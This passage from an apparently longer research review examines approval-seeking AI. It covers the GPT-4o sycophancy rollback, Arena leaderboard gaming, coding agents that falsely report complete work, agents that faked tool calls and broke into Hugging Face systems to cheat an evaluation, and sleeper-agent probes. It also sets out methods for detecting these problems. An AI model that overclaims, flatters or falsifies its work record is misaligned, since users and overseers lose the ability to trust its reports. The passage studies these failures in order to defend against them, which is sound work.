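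The same kinds of behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they weren't limited to one small model. But the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and wrote the instructions that determined what pleased the simulated users. In one situation, users who followed harmful advice always had a good experience afterwards, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic. The experiment shows that a chatbot can find and exploit users who reward harmful behaviour, if they exist, but not how many real users would reward a lie about a booking, or for how long, since most would find out when the tickets failed to arrive.

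Williams and colleagues cited the human study by Wen and colleagues in support of their simulations. Carroll, one of the simulation paper's two lead authors, later helped write the critique of that human study, so this support is weaker than it seemed in 2024.

### An agent that improved

Training on human judgement has also produced an agent that was better by independent measures. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained it in the Playhouse, the simulated house described earlier (*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). The agent first learned by imitating human players. Raters then watched recordings and marked when a player moved towards or away from the goal, for example by picking up the right object or dropping it on the floor. They made 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 episodes, or roughly 30,000 hours of play.

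Two episodes with different rooms and requests are hard to compare, so the team compared moments within the same episode. A mark for progress meant that the later moment was better than the earlier one, and a mark for a mistake meant the opposite. From these judgements, a reward model learned to score how well things stood at any moment. The agent earned the change in that score at each step:

reward = score after the step − score before it

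If the agent picks up the right cup and then drops it, the gain and loss should roughly cancel out. This makes it hard for the agent to collect reward by repeating one approved action, as the boat in CoastRunners did with its bonus items.

When people evaluated the trained agent live, it succeeded 89% of the time, which was 92% or 93% of the human success rate (the paper gives both figures). It did significantly better than the agent that had only imitated people, and it also finished tasks faster.

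The people judging the agent could have made the same mistakes as the raters, but the team also ran six scripted tests, which were scored by a program and never used to train this agent. It did better than the imitation agent on all six, and its success rate at placing one object next to another was about twice as high. Another agent, trained directly on the six tests, did well on them but struggled with people's own requests.

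On a tower-building task, the team collected human judgements, trained an agent, then repeated both steps with the new agent. Raters judged the agent better after each round, and by the second round it scored higher than human players.

Success usually earned more approval than the appearance of success, because most requests concerned objects that raters could see and the agent had already learned to do many of the tasks. The gains were larger for moving and handling objects than for answering questions. The team warns that raters who mark progress moment by moment may teach an agent to avoid a step that looks like a setback, even when that step is the only way to reach the goal.

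### What these experiments leave untested

DeepMind's team did not measure how often people approved the agent's failures before and after training. Wen and colleagues measured false approvals, but only for single answers and short programs. The booking assistant took actions its users could not see, but the users and their approval were simulated.

None of these experiments trained an agent on human judgements of long tasks, such as repairing a codebase, and then independently checked the results to measure how often raters approved incorrect work. The experiments also used models less capable than those of 2026. A more capable agent might make more convincing errors, but it can also earn approval by completing more tasks correctly, so it is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

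Wen and colleagues also left open whether better-qualified raters or more detailed feedback would have reduced the errors. An experiment could test this by showing the same failed attempts to groups of raters who have different amounts of time, or who differ in whether they can see the files the agent changed.

Such an experiment would be expensive but feasible. Researchers would need raters to judge about 160 failed attempts from before training and 160 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approvals from 30% to 45%. Sun and colleagues needed 47 minutes of human time per attempt for computer and phone tasks. At that rate, the experiment would take about 250 hours.

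## Approval-seeking in released assistants and agents

Released systems show what approval-seeking looks like in ordinary use, but its cause is harder to establish there than in an experiment, where researchers can compare two copies of a model trained to differ in one respect. Companies usually change several things at once and publish only part of what they learn.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which around 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,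 which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains these updates with reinforcement learning, combining rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included newer training data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

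The tests before release gave little warning. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Thumbs ratings were therefore used in both training and testing, so the good trial result was weak evidence that the model had become more useful.

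Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its changed tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. It chose to rely on users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update almost certainly made the model more sycophantic, since the behaviour appeared with it and OpenAI withdrew it for that reason. It is less certain how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations, but had no evidence of a general effect. Separating these causes would require retraining the model with and without the new reward, which OpenAI does not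 describe doing.

OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users choose between several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure only if people eventually discover that advice was bad, as they might after investing in a business idea that ChatGPT had praised.

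In its second account, OpenAI said it would change how it decides whether to release a model. It would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update.

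### Llama 4 and private testing

A developer can also win approval by entering a specially tuned model in a public vote. Meta did this in April 2025 with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head results and added the downloadable version to the site.

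The statement shows that Meta tuned the entry to please people, but not what the tuning changed or whether it made the answers less accurate.

The same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused the site of letting a few companies choose which of their scores to make public. They analysed 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google listed under code names. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. A company could see each variant's score, then release the best one and keep the other scores private.

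Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so both sides had an interest in the dispute. But Singh and colleagues also tested their claim on the live site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

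Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the higher score benefits from that noise.

The two sides disagreed more sharply about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20, which cannot both come from one simulation. On Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons and a 100-point lead about 64%. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would differ. If the scores follow a bell curve, they must typically differ from their average by 65 points to produce the 100-point gain, and by 27 points to produce the 50-point gain.

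Arena itself estimated a boost of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a typical random error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models should score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, the same calculation gives about 25 points.

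New votes steadily remove this advantage. If a model gained 25 points by luck from its first 1,000 votes, another 2,000 would reduce the gain to about 8 points. Arena argued that any substantial, lasting boost must come from a better model, and that the purpose of a benchmark is to help companies find their best model.

The argument holds only if voters prefer better answers, because new votes do not correct a mistake that voters share. Singh and colleagues found some evidence that a model can improve on Arena-style requests without improving much elsewhere. When they raised Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little.

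Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model to judge the answers, so the result is not direct evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the site's ranking. That correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on the site's data, so the experiment supports their concern but does not prove it.

Access to such data was uneven. By their estimate, OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the site's data and Google's 19.2%. Downloadable models together received 38.6%, close to Arena's own figure of 40.9%. Arena said that it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that the largest companies often had several of them.

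### What Arena changed

Arena denied that private testing was a secret privilege. It said that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. In an earlier reply, the operators stressed that they published only the score of the model a company released. Willison was reasonably disappointed by this, since it lets a company hide its weaker models' scores.

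Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena instead promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. By September 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, had a broader rule, under which it marked any privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model had received enough votes after its release (LMArena, 2025).

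Arena's rules of 30 April 2026, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), address the problem with Llama 4 more directly. A company that offers a model on Arena before public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs from the one tested, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

An undated and apparently later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule. It also still lets companies test several private variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any of them. Arena defends the practice by arguing that companies test many variations anyway, and that doing so on a public site gives ordinary people a say in which models go forward. Visitors do influence the choice, but they cannot see how many variants were tested and rejected.

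Other changes correct for influences on votes that are unrelated to answer quality. In September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it corrected for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when another model from the same developer had written the earlier part of the conversation.

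Arena makes these corrections by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. In simplified form:

log-odds of choosing A = strength of A − strength of B + effect of the bias

The same method can adjust for style, including length and formatting. Suppose two models are equally good, but one wins 57% of votes because it writes longer answers. The plain formula would put it 50 points ahead, while the adjusted one would attribute that lead to length. The adjustment can also mislead, because some answers are longer because they are more complete. The same correction does not suit every task, either. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it used the plain formula for its web search leaderboard while it investigated.

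Arena's ranking of agents had a similar problem with its steerability score, which did not come from votes. Agents earned credit for fixing a mistake after a user's correction, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that was right the first time earned none. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge.

### Agents that claim more than they did

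An agent overclaims when it reports more or better work than its trajectory shows. This is a particular risk on long tasks because the user may see only the agent's closing report, whereas people who vote on two answers can read both.

To measure this, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents five jobs that required reviewing a collection of files. The agents had to:

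- turn a software team's backlog into a plan
- check a set of mathematical proofs
- audit the security of a billing service
- review the configuration of a company's servers
- decide whether a payments service was ready to launch

Each agent had instructions to explain how it had scoped its review. Each could finish the review, since the files fit within its model's context window.

The researchers tested 12 models. Eight were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each running in its company's own command-line program. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, running in Anthropic's program Claude Code. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused. There were 1,140 attempts in total.

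Smyth and colleagues used the record of tool calls to see which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of attempts. A language model then compared each agent's report with the list of files it had opened. The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each collection to check what the agents missed.

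| What the agent did | Attempts | Share of attempts | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 52.8% included a statement that the review was complete, and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading. Their combined share was 80.4%, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The balance between the two kinds also varied by model. Only 9.8% of Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews included a statement that the review was complete, but 65.9% did not mention the gap.

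Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. The false claim did not cause the misses, since agents that admitted their review was partial missed even more. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim is harmful because a user who is told that a payments service has been fully reviewed may launch it, while a user who is told that the review was partial can ask for the rest.

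Even "opened every file" is a weak guarantee. Among those attempts, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

The researchers also ran 1,200 attempts with six of the models to test the effect of subagents, additional agents that take on part of a job. Agents more often opened every file when they had to use subagents than when they were not allowed to. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. Claude models disclosed gaps less often with subagents, and the GPT models rarely disclosed gaps either way.

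These rates come from demanding jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence over several files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Five jobs are also too few to estimate how often agents overclaim in general.

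### False reports in real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports in which coding agents described their work. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared each report with the record of what the agent had done, and another checked the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%): 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

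This percentage is not directly comparable with those from the file reviews, because Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported statement about the work, including a wrong total, while Smyth and colleagues checked only whether the agent disclosed unopened files.

Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted the problem. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated success. The rest misreported what the agent had observed, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. A few claims fell into more than one group.

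In most of the examples, the agent did real work but overstated the result. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong place, so the user's request was unfinished. Another reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the previous version. Raters who saw only the test results and the health check would probably have approved both agents' work.

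Errors like these take time to sort out. After a challenge, users sent an average of 4.3 further messages or groups of messages. Logged agent activity averaged 12.71 minutes per case (median 5.57), excluding the pauses before users replied. About 40% of users' messages in these cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions. The agents' software was often still broken, so the false report was probably not the only reason for the dissatisfaction.

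The challenged claims are a skewed sample because they include only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted. The 37.24% figure avoids this problem, but it comes from SWE-chat, which contains public projects whose developers chose to share their logs and may be missing abandoned sessions. Yang and colleagues also kept reports in the total when they could not resolve some of the claims, so the true share in this sample may be higher.

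AI developers have begun to track the problem themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards (safety documents published with a release) for Anthropic's Claude 5 models include scores for falsely claiming to have completed a task. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overstating success among the misbehaviours found in coding work. Arena launched an Alignment Index in October 2026 that is based on real agent sessions and covers "deceptive completion", unauthorised actions and false attribution.

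### Whether approval is the cause

OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in 2025, sometimes claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed this to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The same incentive appears in Lang and colleagues' installation example, where hiding a failure earned more approval than showing it.

OpenAI's explanation covers one model, which it developed itself. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether pressure for approval caused the overclaiming they measured, and Yang and colleagues did not examine how the agents they studied were trained.

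Smyth and colleagues also consider an explanation in which no grader ever rewarded a false report. The training jobs may always have had few enough files for the agent to read them all, so that it had always done the work it reported. Training could not then have distinguished an agent that reports truthfully from one that ends every job by announcing completion, because the two would behave differently only on longer jobs. If so, the agent would have needed harder jobs in training, and a more careful grader would not have helped because there were no false reports to catch.

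Neither explanation accounts for why agents stop reading. Smyth and colleagues point to studies in which agents trained on short tasks stopped early even when they had time to continue. Some false reports may also originate with subagents, since Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them.

Agents might also claim a complete review because they have lost track of what they read, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Such mistakes would be most likely when an agent had missed only a file or two, yet agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

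Evidence from other systems makes it more plausible that grading plays a role. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts how an agent's tools will respond. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an automatic judge without making the predictions more accurate. But Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which persuasive answers that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

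A more direct example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Some of them expected the scorer to read their trajectories and tried ways of falsifying the record. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. These agents were trying to satisfy a scorer, and their behaviour does not show why other agents claim to have read files they never opened.

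OpenAI says it reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that work, and 93.6% of the models' incomplete file reviews were misleading. Nobody has measured the same models without the training, so this result does not show that the training failed. The training may also have been too narrow for what users need. The file reviews could be finished, and an agent that has learned to admit when a task is impossible may not have learned to admit that it stopped halfway.

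## Detecting and limiting the pursuit of approval

When raters approve more of an agent's work after training, the agent may have improved, or the raters may be missing more of its failures. An evaluator can tell the difference by giving raters attempts already known to be failures and counting how many they approve.

### An audit with known failures

The audit needs tasks whose results can be checked without the raters. For example, a coding task can have hidden tests, and a simulated shop keeps a record of what the agent bought. The evaluator runs the agent on the same tasks before and after training and confirms which attempts failed. The evaluator then mixes the failures with successes, because raters who saw almost nothing but failures would soon notice and become more suspicious than usual. Raters judge the attempts with their usual form and time limit, and see as much of the agent's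 work as they usually do.

The approval rate depends on how often the agent succeeds and on how raters treat its successes and failures:

approval = success rate × true approval rate + failure rate × false approval rate

The true approval rate is the share of successful attempts that raters approve. The example below uses false approval rates close to those that Wen and colleagues measured for passage questions with a task-specific reward. The success rate and true approval rate are assumptions.

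| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True approval rate | 90% | 90% |
| False approval rate | 41% | 65% |
| Overall approval | 65.5% | 77.5% |
| Failures among approved attempts | 31% | 42% |

Approval rises by 12 points although the agent's work is no better. An evaluator who knows the raters' error rates can work back to the success rate, much as epidemiologists estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

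success rate = (approval − false approval rate) ÷ (true approval rate − false approval rate)

With the new false approval rate, this gives (77.5 − 65) ÷ (90 − 65), or 50%, which is correct. The old rate gives (77.5 − 41) ÷ (90 − 41), or 74.5%. Correcting with an outdated error rate is worse than not correcting, since it raises the false gain from 12 points to 24.5. Evaluators therefore need to measure rater error again after every round of training, using failures by the newly trained agent.

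Even an up-to-date correction can be imprecise. If the 65% false approval rate comes from 100 failed attempts, its margin of error is about 9 points, and the corrected success rate could be from 20% to 64%. With 400 failed attempts, the range narrows to between 39% and 58%. Approval becomes a weaker indicator of success as the false approval rate nears the true approval rate, and if the two are equal, the success rate can't be estimated from approval.

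Which failures to examine also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If training teaches the agent to solve the easy tasks, its remaining failures will be on harder ones, which raters may misjudge no matter which agent attempted them. To find out whether failures have become more convincing, the evaluator should therefore compare only tasks that the agent failed both before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did. To correct the success rate, the evaluator needs the false approval rate for all the agent's current failures.

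When ordinary tasks produce too few confirmed failures, an evaluator can plant a defect for the agent to find. If an agent reviews a payments service and misses a planted security flaw, the evaluator knows exactly what it missed. Smyth and colleagues listed every file and line needed to identify each defect they planted, then tested the list with a language model. The model had to report the defect when it saw only the relevant files and stop reporting it once the researchers had removed it. They also confirmed that nobody could identify the defect without all the listed files.

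The audit's main weakness is that it uses tasks with checkable results, while people mostly rate tasks without them. Raters who catch 80% of faulty programs may catch a much smaller share of bad holiday plans. Planted defects have a similar limit, because the agent's own mistakes may look quite different from the planted ones.

### A probe that worked only on planted flaws

Wen and colleagues found such a difference when they tested a probe, a small program that checks a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) for signs of bad behaviour. Earlier researchers had built one from just two short examples, in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. They used the difference between the two examples' activations to score other outputs for suspicious behaviour.

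The earlier researchers tried the probe on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. The probe's AUROC was 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen flawed output a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one.

Wen and colleagues replaced the simple difference with a small neural network and tried many settings. Even the best version did little better than guessing on programs from their own model, which had learned to mislead raters without anyone intending it to.

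One possible explanation is that a trigger puts the sleeper agent into a distinct internal state, whereas a model trained for approval may write faulty and correct programs in the same state, perhaps without representing the faulty ones as faulty. The test covered only one kind of probe and one fairly small model, so other probes might work better, but developers should not rely on a detector that has caught only deliberate flaws.

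### Showing raters what the agent did

If raters see only an agent's closing report, a convincing report is enough to win approval. Smyth and colleagues found that most reports on unfinished file reviews were misleading. Showing raters the trajectory lets them notice the gap between the report and the work, but they may still miss it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants supervised a web-browsing agent through a display that listed its steps alongside screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants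 noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

Another participant ordered a pizza through the agent. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed this although the browser showed only two. A log can contain the agent's own description of its actions, so raters also need evidence the agent did not write, such as the basket itself.

In the second study, participants judged finished attempts using one of three summaries, each linked to screenshots. They could also open the full record. The table shows how often they judged the agent's answer correctly.

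| Summary | When the answer was wrong | When the answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Flow chart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Written explanation with citations | 52% | 83% |
| List of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. An overview of sensible steps can hide the one that went wrong, while a list of requirements shows raters what the answer must satisfy. The differences between the summaries are tentative, because each type was used with different tasks and participants made fewer than 25 judgements of wrong answers with each.

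The third study tested an interface that combined lessons from the first two. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Better displays can help people who already know that something is wrong. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about recorded coding sessions, using either ordinary logs or a visual display of the agent's steps. The researchers, who built the display, report that it helped people answer more accurately and quickly. But for some questions, people had to locate an error or explain its cause, so they knew there was one to find. Ordinary raters don't get that hint and may not look closely. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described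 overseeing agents through spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews.

An evaluator can make close inspection more likely by asking raters to check each requirement separately and point to the evidence for it. For a coding task, the evidence might be a list of changed files and the output of tests that the evaluator ran. The most useful additions help raters tell a real success from an apparent one, like the lines that helped them judge the robot hand's depth.

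### More time and expertise for a sample

Specialists are too expensive to judge every attempt, so an evaluator can have crowd raters do that and have specialists re-examine a random sample of the attempts the crowd approved. In the example at the start of this section, specialists who made no mistakes would find that 31% of approved attempts had failed before training and 42% after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, they would need to examine about 320 approved attempts from each version of the agent, which would take 640 hours at an hour per attempt.

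An evaluator who wants to estimate the success rate should sample some rejected attempts as well as approved ones, because a sample of only approved attempts leaves out any good work that the crowd rejected.

Crowd raters may improve with practice alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowdworkers to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time in an early round and 82.7% in a later one, after the pool had gained experience. The rounds may have involved different people, and some may have seen the same sentences before, so practice may not account for the whole improvement.

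Wen and colleagues gave all the raters in each task the same time limit, so they did not test whether extra time would protect raters from an agent trained to win their approval. Specialists can also share the crowd's blind spots, particularly if the agent has hidden the relevant evidence from everyone.

### Judging after the consequences are known

Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. A shopping assistant that falsely promises an 8K television may get a high rating if the customer rates it before the television arrives. Hindsight feedback avoids this problem by collecting the rating after the person knows the result.

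*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the results of following a chatbot's advice, because waiting for real results would slow training. In its marketplace task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, while a simulated customer had to ask about them. After the customer decided what to buy, a language model simulated the outcome, such as the customer discovering whether the product had the required feature. The customer rated the chatbot only after seeing this outcome. The outcome depended on the product and not on the chatbot's description of it, so the chatbot gained nothing by exaggerating.

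The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, and half used each version. Every participant had a requirement to meet and rated the chatbot twice, once after deciding whether to buy and again at the end. Before the second rating, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
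|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The actual benefit was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1. Someone who looked only at the immediate ratings would have concluded that the chatbots were about equally good.

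The human test is good evidence that people can be satisfied at first with a bad result. The evidence for the training method is weaker because a language model supplied both the feedback and the outcomes during training. The shopping task also had an unusually clear outcome, and a simulator is less likely to predict, for example, that an agent's change to a payroll system will underpay some staff six months later.

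When results arrive quickly, developers can wait for them before asking users to rate an agent's work. The owner of an online shop could rate an agent's new checkout page after a week of sales instead of on the day it is finished. The developer would need to follow up with owners who don't reply, since those who do may be unusually pleased or angry.

### Asking another AI for help

An AI assistant can search a long trajectory and point out possible faults, but raters may accept its assessments without checking them, as the crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's suggested labels seem to have done. The assistance is then least useful for failures that the assistant missed, which are the ones where raters most need help.

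Jain and colleagues varied how much of their fact-checking AI's work they showed to raters, using 280 sentences about which the AI was unsure. Showing raters search results with selected quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well made raters more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

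Jain and colleagues also tried a simple debate, in which raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Raters did about as well as without help. The two sides could not answer each other, so the result does not rule out that longer debates could help. The paper cites earlier research suggesting that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not. It also notes that CriticGPT, a model that points out errors, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

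Showing quotations alone had helped earlier, but it made no significant difference in the later round, when the raters had more practice. In that round, showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made their ratings worse.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a larger study, with tasks closer to the oversight of agents. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on questions that included whether an agent's plan was safe and whether a model was being deceptive. Some raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. Others worked through smaller questions prepared by Gemini, which filled in the answers it was confident about.

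| Majority verdict of three raters | Unaided | With help from Sonnet | With help from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Right when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Right when Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Recognised an unsafe agent plan | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. The share of unsafe plans they missed rose from about 10% to 19% with Sonnet's help and 15% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not prove the assistance caused the differences. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a less harmful version of the same pattern. On questions where the AI had low confidence, its suggestions raised human accuracy by 17.4 points when one AI answer was right, but produced no significant gain when it was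 wrong.

Keeping human and AI judgements separate can preserve the value of a second opinion. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used the majority verdict of unaided people. This method was 89.3% accurate on all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for a human majority. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people saw the AI's quotations.

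Shi and colleagues could not reproduce this gain reliably. They tried 260 ways of setting up the choice between human and AI answers, and the results averaged 0.3 points below always using whichever source was better overall. The AI's confidence did not predict its errors well enough.

Raters are safer with an assistant that finds relevant passages in the record than with one that gives a verdict. Evaluators should test any assistant on failures it misses, because average accuracy can hide the harm it does in those cases.

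### Checking automatically what a program can check

A program can check an agent's work by running the code, looking up an order or comparing the agent's claims with its trajectory, and a confident-sounding report does not make these checks more lenient. People can then judge the rest.

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check each claim in a coding agent's report against the record of its work. They tested it on 2,356 claims they had already checked themselves. It flagged 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When simply asked to look for such claims, the same model found 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. In one case, FaithDetector flagged an agent that had promised a list with infinite scrolling but built one with a "Load more" button.

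FaithDetector still missed 13% of the bad claims. It also checks only what the report asserts, so an agent that skipped half the files could avoid an alarm by not mentioning it. To catch such omissions, an evaluator has to compare the work with the original request.

Tests can also create false confidence. Yang and colleagues describe another case, in which an agent told the user that a plug-in should start normally after it passed its start-up test in 19 milliseconds. The test had used a stand-in for the real program, and the plug-in froze as soon as the user tried it.

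*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checklist for assessing how an agent does its work. A language model reads the whole trajectory and answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent looked up a required fact. The paper reports a small study of 20 research tasks. On one task, an agent pretended to run a calculation, another carried out nearly all the required steps but got the answer wrong, and a third followed the procedure less closely but got it right. A checklist can expose made-up tool use, but it cannot replace a check of the result. It may also penalise an agent for finding a better method that the designers did not expect.

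Agents can also exploit any check in the training reward, like the two easy tests that Wen and colleagues used as a reward. Developers should keep some checks out of training and use them only to evaluate the finished agent.

### Fresh labels and limits on training

Developers can also collect fresh labels on the agent's latest attempts during training. These labels can correct a reward model's own errors, as they probably would have in Pong, but not errors that the raters share.

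A developer should run the audit alongside each batch of labels. If the false approval rate has risen, the developer should improve what raters can see before collecting more labels.

Limiting how far the agent moves from its starting model, as in Gans's example, can keep a rare trick from becoming common, but too strict a limit also prevents real improvement. Confirmed results are a better guide to choosing the limit than approval. Suppose a developer saves three versions of an agent during training, and raters approve 90% of each version's successes:

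| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
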